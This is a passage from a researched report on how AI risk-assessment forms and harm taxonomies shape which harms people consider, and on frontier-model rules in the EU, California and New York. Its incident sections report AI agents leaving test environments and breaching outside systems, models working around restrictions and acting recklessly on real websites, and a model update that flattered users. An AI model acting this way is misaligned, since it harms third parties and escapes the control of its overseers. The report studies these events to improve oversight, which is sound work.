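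Even researchers who had little structure to follow often returned to the same few topics. Authors in one field read much the same papers, and *AI Ethics Statements* also found that the authors were concentrated in certain places and institutions. Similar answers on a form are therefore poor evidence that its headings narrowed anyone's thinking.

The conference's switch from a required statement to a checklist also can't show whether the form affects which harms authors name. A "yes" on the checklist shows only that a paper discusses harms, so a researcher would have to read each paper to find out which ones. Fewer harms in the 2021 papers could mean only that authors wrote less once the statement was no longer required. The two years also had different papers and many different authors. To test the checklist's effect, the conference could randomly assign submissions to one format or the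 other and give both the same space to describe harms.

### Blank and copied risk sections

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model, including its uses and limitations. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined the cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as they stood in July 2024:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Models on the site | 765,973 |
| Models with a card | 461,181 |
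| Cards with a section on risks or limitations | 64,116 |
| Different risk sections, without duplicates | 2,672 |

Only 14% of the model cards had a risk section, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of another card's. That leaves about one original risk section for every 170 cards. Risk sections were more common among popular models in an earlier analysis that Rao and colleagues cite, which found them on 17% of all cards but on 39% of the 100 most downloaded.

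Some of the copying is probably reasonable, because developers often publish a slightly altered version of somebody else's model, and the original's limitations usually still apply. But the alteration may bring a new risk that is missing from the copied text. If someone retrains a general model to answer medical questions, for example, the original card may not cover dosages. The researchers also searched for headings such as "limitations", so their count would have missed risks discussed elsewhere on a card.

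Blank sections are a different problem from narrowing, because they contain no list of harms that a heading could have shortened. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, report a similar problem in a technology organisation. (RAI stands for responsible AI.) Its governance team had written templates and offered coaching, yet one data scientist skipped the template's section on fairness. Another, asked about possible concerns, immediately answered that the project had none. Better categories wouldn't have helped either of them much.

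### Which harms get a heading

When assessors do engage with a form, its categories matter more, and AI harm taxonomies disagree about what these should be. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues to define nine types of harm, with 69 more specific harms under them. They then compared their list with eight others:

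| Type of harm | Other taxonomies that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Psychological | 7 |
| Political and economic | 7 |
| Physical | 6 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 6 |
| Societal and cultural | 6 |
| Financial and business | 5 |
| Loss of autonomy | 3 |
| Reputational | 3 |
| Environmental | 3 |

None of the eight taxonomies includes all nine types of harm. A company that bases its form on one of them will therefore have no heading for at least one type that another company's form may include.

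The comparison favours the new taxonomy because the nine types came from it, so it alone was certain to include them all. A type missing from all nine taxonomies wouldn't appear in the table. Abercrombie and colleagues also concentrated on near-term and documented harms, which is sensible for classifying incidents but leaves out much of what an assessor of new technology has to imagine. They expect to add further types, and they quote a UN advisory body that called a complete list for all time a "fool's errand".

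*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the same labels to 1,901 AI incidents and to passages in companies' risk disclosures. Comparing the two can show which labelled harms companies leave out, but a harm that fits none of the labels could go unnoticed in both.

A general heading can also be too vague for a particular setting. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) uses education as its example. Students accept more supervision than most adults would, but they need a place where they can safely make mistakes. If an AI tutor keeps a permanent record of every wrong answer, an assessor who sees the heading "privacy" may check that the records are secure and never ask whether they make students afraid to try. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want people in each sector to rework the general categories. Their argument is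 plausible, but they don't test whether the reworked lists help assessors find more harms.

### What people can name once the list is gone

*Farsight* (2024) describes an experiment that measured what people could think of before and after using a taxonomy. The participants were 42 Google employees who had experience of writing prompts for language models. Each of them

1. spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help;
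2. spent up to 25 minutes on a tool that detects toxic text, this time with an aid;
3. spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

Fourteen people used each of three aids. The first was a written guide that combined questions about the people affected with a taxonomy of 20 harm categories. The second was Farsight, which shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest how a product might be used, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. The third, Farsight Lite, left out the interactive diagram that let users expand and edit those suggestions.

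| Aid | Average change in harms named without help |
|---|---|
| Guide with taxonomy | −0.14 |
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |

The guide's result counts against strong narrowing. People who had just worked through 20 categories named almost as many harms as before, and the slight fall came from three participants who may have been tired from using the guide. But practice on one summariser should help with the next, which could hide a small loss. Every group used an aid for the middle task, so we don't know how much people would have improved without one. Listed harms could also have replaced unlisted ones without changing the total. Several participants described the taxonomy as a "mental checklist", which suggests that they still had it in mind during the third task.

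Before using an aid, most participants started from ways the product could fail, such as a wrong summary, much as an engineer using FMEA would. After using any of the three aids, more of them started from who would use the product and for what. Farsight had the largest effect on whether people considered those who never use the product, harms that follow from other harms, and harms that occur when the product works as intended. Students using the article summariser to cheat on homework is an example of the last kind, as is the fitness map that revealed a military base.

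It's hard to say whether the extra harms were worth naming. Seven raters shared the work of scoring the study's 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Their scores didn't differ significantly between the aids, but the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the scores could hide a real difference in quality.

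### Stories for people who don't want to fill in the form

Nahar and colleagues took a different approach with people who saw little point in these assessments. They generated short stories about a participant's project and selected those that were concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these "sticky stories", software that schedules lift repairs keeps putting off work on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down and traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

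In the experiment, 29 practitioners each completed two fairness sections from Microsoft's form, one with stories and one without. Some saw two sticky stories, and the rest saw two ordinary ones that a language model had written from a simple prompt.

| | Minutes spent | Harms named | New harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form alone, then | 7.5 | 1.46 | |
| ordinary stories | 8.3 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
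| Form alone, then | 5.4 | 1.31 | |
| sticky stories | 16.6 | 2.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky stories helped people name more harms and more kinds of harm. Five participants who had left the harms blank in the first section added some after reading sticky stories. Readers of ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked to copy and paste a scenario into the form.

Part of the gain may have come from the extra time. People with sticky stories spent about three times as long on the task and named one more harm, so they found fewer harms per minute than before. Somebody who spent 16 minutes on the form without stories might have done as well, but these participants had chosen to spend about five. The stories may have helped mainly because reluctant people put more work into the task when they had them.

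The experiment also provides little evidence about harms outside fairness. Both sections concerned fairness, so a participant who thought of pollution would have had no obvious place to record it. The story generator started from a preset list of fairness harms, and the researchers used a taxonomy to measure variety.

### Crossing lists and matching incidents

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) generates examples of harm with a grid that resembles the Leopold matrix for environmental impacts. Its rows are the people an AI system might affect, and its columns are ways the system might go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. For each box, the tool writes the start of a scene and asks online workers or a language model what harm follows.

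The workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 harms across five uses of AI, including hiring and disease diagnosis. They came up with similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, and their combined set was more varied than either one's alone. Nine responsible AI professionals who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether assessors should use the tool from the start or only after making their own list, and they pointed out that someone still has to review all the text.

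A grid of errors can leave out harms that don't come from errors. It has no column, for example, for a hiring system that judges every applicant correctly but puts the company's recruiters out of work. *ECHO* (2025) also starts with scenes, which combine types of AI bias with the people affected, but then asks about the harm in multiple-choice questions based on a taxonomy. A reader who imagines a harm outside the taxonomy may find no answer that fits.

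*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) takes its examples from past AI incidents, matching them to a new product by features such as technology, users and setting. After seeing the matches, 21 participants rated their revised risk plans higher than their original ones on all 11 measures. But they were judging their own work, and the study had no comparison group that spent the extra time on its plans without seeing the matches.

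The more useful result for form designers is that completed forms gave no sign that features were missing. The original system described each product with eight features, and software had to choose one permitted value for each. The software did so for all 755 products added later, even though the share classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. But when Tang and colleagues asked people what the comparison had missed, the answers led them to add 13 more features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

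### Starting from a diagram instead

Systems analysis starts with how a system makes and corrects decisions rather than with harm categories. Some researchers have argued for applying this kind of engineering hazard analysis to AI. For the interviewing chatbot, an STPA analyst would look at commands such as "reject this applicant" and at what the company learns afterwards. The company can see how the people it hires perform, but it never finds out how those it rejected would have done. The chatbot could therefore turn away good applicants for years without anybody noticing. An assessor working from the heading "fairness" might ask about bias but is less likely to notice the missing feedback.

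Job losses among recruiters would be harder to find with STPA, since no single command causes them. The analyst would have to name unemployment as a loss at the outset. A general-purpose chatbot is even harder to analyze, because its users decide what it does and the analyst can't draw all of those uses in one diagram. We can't tell from the comparison on the car's braking system, which had one analyst per method, whether STPA would find more harms in AI systems than a form would.

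### Longer lists that may look the same

An aid can lengthen every assessor's list and still reduce the variety among assessors' lists. Suppose ten companies assess similar chatbots. Without help, each company names six harms, including four that all the companies name and two that only it names. When all ten use the same language model, each names ten harms, but nine of them are standard suggestions that the model gives every company.

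| | Harms on each list | Shared by all ten companies | Found by only one company | Different harms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| With a model | 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Each company's list is longer, but the industry as a whole names five fewer different harms. Studies that count harms per person, as the Farsight experiment did, can't detect this loss. Researchers would need to pool the lists and count the different harms.

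Some evidence suggests that models produce similar outputs by default. Nahar and colleagues found that simple prompts often led to generic stories that repeated familiar themes of race and gender. To get more variety, they had the model rewrite its stories with the earlier ones as examples to avoid, then chose from the most unusual groups. A model acting as judge rated 78% of the results surprising, compared with 35% of the ordinary stories. The process used 46 times as much text, so a company that just asks a chatbot for a list of risks is unlikely to get the same benefit.

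Tools that draw on existing documents can make risk reports more alike. Rao and colleagues developed one that fills in a model's risk report with risks from the model cards of similar models and from past incidents. In a preliminary study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary model card, and it would certainly improve on a blank section. But similar models will tend to receive similar reports, and because the tool gives higher priority to risks that have already caused an incident, a harm that has never happened will start lower on the list.

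*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* proposes training models on news coverage, because expert-written frameworks may overlook social and cultural effects. News would add other points of view, but probably also the preference for dramatic harms that psychologists found in newspapers decades ago.

The result from *AHA!* is more encouraging because people and the model each listed types of harm that the other had missed. This suggests that an organisation gains most when its staff make their own list before they see the model's. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) give similar advice in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, based on ten workshops with 54 participants. They recommend that AI offer hints instead of solutions early on, and start a conversation only when a team is stuck.

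Govers and colleagues' workshops included two structured methods and a blank canvas, each with the same three stages of work, so the design could also help separate the effects of structure from those of AI. The main findings concern AI, which improved assessments of a companion chatbot but brought only limited gains for a system that allocates kidneys to patients. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the necessary expertise. Newer models may well know more about transplants, but if every hospital uses the same model, their assessments could still have the same gaps.

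## What do frontier model risk documents ask, and what have they missed?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Companies that develop one now write risk documents under European and Californian rules as well as their own policies, and New York's rules take effect in January 2027. These rules and policies all concentrate on a few extreme harms, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European rules also require developers to look for unlisted harms, which the two state laws don't. In 2026, several models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The lists already had headings for that kind of harm, so more headings probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins. The developers seem either to have missed that a test could cause this harm or to have taken the possibility too lightly.

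### Europe's named risks, and the search for others

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and a company can show compliance by other means. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks:

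- enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must then look for other risks, starting with a list of possible ones under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination, the environment, non-human welfare and concentration of power, and also consider past incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones count as systemic.

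The experiments on memory and brainstorming roughly support using broad headings with varied examples. But unnamed risks, unlike named ones, have to pass a legal test. They must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Older and weaker models also give biased advice about job applicants, for example, so a developer could argue that this risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The developer's staff would have thought of the harm and then left it out because of a definition, much as the US railway board could leave out oil refining.

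Named risks also get stricter treatment later in the process. For each one, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For an unnamed risk, it may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers aren't suitable. This flexibility is sensible because some harms, such as a chatbot's effect on someone's mental health, depend heavily on the person using it. But it also makes it easier for a developer to accept an unnamed risk with little scrutiny.

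The developer sends its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer has to describe how it searched for unnamed risks, but the Code doesn't expressly require a list of the risks it considered and dropped. HAZOP teams, by contrast, usually record the deviations they dismiss and say why. The AI Office can request the developer's key decisions, so it could probably find out about a discarded risk if it thought to ask.

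Developers may also reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. They can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, provided they foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The rule avoids a lot of pointless repetition, but someone who starts from last year's scenarios may find it harder to think of a new one.

### Closed lists in California and New York

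California's law has no such search. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
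2. without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

A harm that arises any other way isn't a catastrophic risk under this law, however many people it hurts. But the phrase "evading control" could cover many kinds of accident.

The words "single incident" may exclude as many harms as the list does. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and one in 100,000 suffers a serious injury after following it. That makes 100 serious injuries, twice the threshold, but each is a separate incident. This law would not require the company to assess the risk, even if its staff could foresee every injury.

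A company may include additional harms in its published framework, but large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so each risk they add creates a duty that the state can enforce. This gives them a reason to leave risks out. A company that wants a reputation for caution might still add them, though its lawyers could well advise against it.

New York has copied California's definition. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same three routes to harm, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the definitions match. Under the act, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*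 (2026).

The states differ in how easily they can update the list. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it isn't required to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". The review can therefore change which companies fill in the form without changing the harms listed on it. From 2028, New York's regulator will publish a yearly report in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law.

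In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also complained that scanning developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. This may have improved, because the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and begun briefing other EU bodies on new capabilities and incidents.

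### What the companies track

The largest developers wrote their own frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind has a *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Anthropic has a *Responsible Scaling Policy* and publishes risk reports. The table compares these policies with the public rules. The dates matter because companies revise their policies often.

| Document | Harms it names | Other harms |
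|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Developers must list "risks that could stem from the model and be systemic" |
| California SB 53 | Weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | No residual clause: the model must be "doing any of the following" |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No residual clause, but a yearly report may contain "recommended updates to this article, if any" |
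| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five "research categories" that OpenAI studies without full thresholds |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Google DeepMind expects to revise the list as research advances |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy and 2026 reports | Chemical and biological weapons; AI-accelerated research; misalignment in high-stakes settings | The 2025 policy kept a watch list for capabilities without a threshold, such as cyber operations |

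(Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.)

OpenAI's 2025 version tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Requiring harms to be measurable is understandable, because it's hard to set a threshold for something nobody can measure, but it also excludes harms that nobody has a test for yet, which are the ones most likely to come as a surprise. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, included a continuing effort to find "unknown unknowns". Unlike most residual categories, this one came with somebody assigned to fill it.

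The lists overlap heavily, perhaps because many experts have independently found the most serious dangers, but perhaps also because they read each other's work and some move between the same few organisations. Templates may add to the similarity. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework, drawn mainly from the EU Code, with sample wording and blanks for a developer to fill in. METR notes that it isn't necessarily ideal. A small developer will probably write a better document with it, but when two frameworks start from the same template, we learn little from their agreement about what both have missed.

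### Has anyone used the open category?

Published documents are a poor place to look for the answer. Under the Code, developers give the AI Office their full reports but must publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive details. A risk that a developer identified and then dismissed is therefore unlikely to appear in what it publishes.

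System cards, the long documents that companies publish with new models, often cover more than the listed harms, but they did so before the Code existed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had a section on people becoming emotionally reliant on the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, examined whether the model might have welfare. The final Code, which includes "non-human welfare" among its examples, came out two months later. An unusual section in a 2026 card could therefore reflect a company's own interests rather than the duty to search.

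The GPT-4o card also shows how differently a company can treat listed and unlisted risks. OpenAI tested and rated each of the four risks it then tracked (cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and model autonomy), while emotional reliance got a few paragraphs and a promise of further study. Under OpenAI's framework, a high enough rating could stop a release, but nothing in the paragraphs on emotional reliance could, and this difference mattered a year later.

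### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who simply talked to the model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the good results, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

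OpenAI had foreseen the risk of sycophancy. Its published rules for how its models should behave already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing it for some time. But they gave it too little weight, which was easier to do because they had no test for it.

The episode also comes unusually close to the comparison that would show narrowing, because people without a fixed list of questions noticed a problem that the standard measurements of the same model missed. But the testers didn't name the harm or predict how serious it would be. They have presumably felt uneasy about other updates that turned out fine, which don't get a public explanation. To find out how often its testers are right, OpenAI would need to compare their unease with the outcomes of many launches.

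The framework for catastrophic risks would have done little to catch the flattery. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its tracked categories ten days before the update, but even a persuasion test might well have missed it, because that category mainly concerned a model's power to change people's opinions. The EU's "harmful manipulation" also fits poorly, because it describes a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, and nobody had planned the flattery. "Public mental health" fits better. The Code gives it as an example of a risk outside its named categories, so a company that works through the open list today should at least come across a relevant term.

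OpenAI responded by making such problems a possible reason to block a launch. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, more than a year after the system card had discussed it.

### When the test was the hazard

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the best-known incident of 2026, which happened during a safety test. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its security. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and had left their test environment during an internal evaluation of their cybersecurity skills.

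Every list in the table has a heading that is at least close to this. The EU Code names both cyberattacks and loss of control, and California in effect does too. SB 53 also requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

The Code mostly describes cyber risk as coming from a model that helps malicious people, but apparently nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so someone filling in a risk document will tend to list them as a safeguard. Like the warfarin clinic's task diagram, a risk assessment can have too narrow a boundary, covering what a model might do after release but not the test itself.

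There is also evidence that OpenAI had a warning. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that safety experts who investigated the case found that staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let training continue. If that's right, part of the route to the breach was visible two months earlier. Unusual messages are very different from a break-in at another company, so this doesn't prove that anyone foresaw the breach. But "foreseen but underweighted" describes at least the loss of control better than "unforeseen" does.

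Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

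This harm needed both a wrong network setting, which left the environment unsealed, and a reckless model that did not stop when something looked real. Either fault alone does little damage, so an analyst who considers one fault at a time, as in a standard FMEA, could judge each of them tolerable. Assessors probably had a category for this harm but did not foresee the route to it. However, misconfigured networks are not unusual, and an engineer may have raised the possibility in a document that nobody outside the company has seen.

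In October, Anthropic reported less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Fortune* reported that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and that the tip was marked as spam. Definitions that start at 50 casualties or $1 billion exclude these cases. That's reasonable in a document about catastrophes, but small cases can reveal a route to harm before it leads to a large case.

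| Event | Was there a category? | Most likely explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update, 2025 | Not among OpenAI's tracked risks, but in its behaviour rules | Foreseen and underweighted | Testers' unease was vague |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Yes | Partly foreseen and underweighted | The warning signs may not have pointed to a break-in |
| Claude break-ins, 2026 | Yes | Route not foreseen | Internal documents may have mentioned it |
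| False police tip, 2026 | Not for harms this small | No category, because of the severity threshold | Developers may track small harms elsewhere |

Hindsight makes all these judgements less reliable than they look. Besides its headings and examples, the Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, including access to tools, weak infrastructure security and "lawlessness". With so many entries, you can match almost any accident to one of them afterwards. A fairer method would be to show documents from before July 2026 to people who know nothing of the incidents and ask which events they would expect. If they never mention a break-in during a test, the headings alone weren't enough to suggest it.

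### What outside reviewers found

Some developers let outsiders check their risk documents. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was the same, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

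METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. In a separate assessment of this acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means everyone else has to rely on METR's word.

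Both subjects had their own headings in Anthropic's documents. The problem was the evidence under those headings, and checking whether the list of risks was complete would not have revealed it. METR's reviews are good evidence that naming a risk doesn't ensure an adequate assessment of it. They are less informative about unlisted risks, because a reviewer who examines one section of a report works within the scope its writers chose and may have no reason to ask what a missing section would have said.

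### Which incidents have to be reported

Incident reports could tell developers and regulators which harms their lists lack, but the rules for reporting are lists too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own requirements:

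| Rule | What a developer must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days |
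| New York | "Critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office.

The boundaries of a "serious incident" are uncertain. The Code names a serious cybersecurity breach as a trigger, but the Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, doesn't mention cybersecurity separately. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. A break-in that a company repairs within a day might not count as serious harm to property.

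It is also unclear whether the rules apply before a model's release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu considers this a serious gap, since the models most likely to escape a test are often unreleased. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models even if developers never release them to the public. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. If both had been, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for staying silent.

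California's definition is narrower. A "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a loss of control causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

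The Hugging Face breach apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage. Only the last item could fit, and lawyers could argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice. So a developer has to assess the risk that its model will evade control, but might not have to report it when the model does. The state could still learn of such a case from the confidential summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send it, normally every three months.

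The EU Code handles near misses better. Developers must consider them when listing possible risks, and must update their reports if a near miss undermines their reasons for judging a model's risks acceptable. A near miss at one company can therefore add a risk to that company's list, although other companies may never hear about it.

Incident reporting forms, like risk templates, may narrow which harms people consider. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the form the Commission has published for serious incidents with the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises a draft template and guidance for the Act's broader incident rules because they are based on the assumption that one system causes one event. If three companies' trading agents react to each other and together cause a loss, each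 company could truthfully report that its own agent worked properly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess risks and report incidents. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who could report a harm that their employer discussed but left out.

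*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the summer's events as the rules' first real trial. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The answer to the last question could show whether an incident leads a developer to add a new route to harm or only to write more under an existing heading. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

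New York is also preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated team on 17 November. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

Even full answers about the number of incidents won't show how often tests go wrong unless companies also report how many tests they ran. Four break-ins in 400 comparable tests is a rate of 1%, while four in 400,000 is 0.001%. The known incidents are also unrepresentative. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and announced it before OpenAI said anything, but a less visible failure inside a company's own network might never have come to light. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies still decide how, when and what to report. A developer that discloses ten incidents may be more careless than one that discloses none,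 or it may be looking harder for them.

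## How can a form leave room for harms it does not list?

An organisation can keep its fixed headings and still leave room for other harms, mainly by having assessors write their own lists before they see the headings. Experiments give some support to two related techniques, imagining that a project has already failed and discussing possible frauds as a team. But there is little evidence on how either technique compares with using a form, and people who find new risks often don't change their plans. Forms also have advantages over a blank page that are worth keeping.

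### What fixed forms do well

A form makes every assessor at least look at the harms on it, including routine ones such as omitted doses, which two hospital teams overlooked. It also makes assessments more alike. Emmons and colleagues cite a study at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, which found that the risks people identified and reported early in a design varied a lot. The researchers concluded that checklists would make the reporting more consistent.

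Consistency matters most to someone comparing several developers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, argues that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Suppose two developers test how much their models help novices in a laboratory, and novices with either model complete 30% of the steps. The first developer compares them with novices who can search the internet and complete 20%, so it reports a gain of 10 percentage points. The second compares them with novices who have only a textbook and complete 10%, so it reports a gain of 20 points. The second model looks twice as dangerous, though the two may be equally capable.

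GovAI recommends a standardised format for reporting such gains. It also notes that developers have mostly evaluated ordinary public releases and have considered "trusted access" programmes, in which selected users get a model on special terms, less consistently. A required row for these programmes would broaden most assessments, so adding to a form can also reduce omissions.

Fixed rows are easier to enforce than a general duty to think broadly. A developer that would rather not discuss a subject can leave it out if the form has no row for it, but a required row forces the developer to either leave a visible gap or write something a regulator can challenge.

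Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, wants to extend this advantage to the judgement calls behind a safety claim. One example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses dangerous tasks in capability tests, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities but avoids missing a real one. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule, 40% if refusals count as failures and 57% if the tester excludes them.

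Martino Lena proposes that the regulator publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make such choices. Developers would have to disclose and explain each choice, but the regulator wouldn't tell them what to choose. This should make outliers easier to spot. Like other lists, however, it would omit any choice that nobody has recognised as a choice.

### Remedies and what researchers have measured

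Most proposed remedies add a step before or after the fixed rows, so an organisation can try them without losing these advantages. The evidence for these remedies varies widely in how close it comes to counting hazards.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What the evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Free listing before the form | Headings steer what people think of | Project risks found, with no comparison group |
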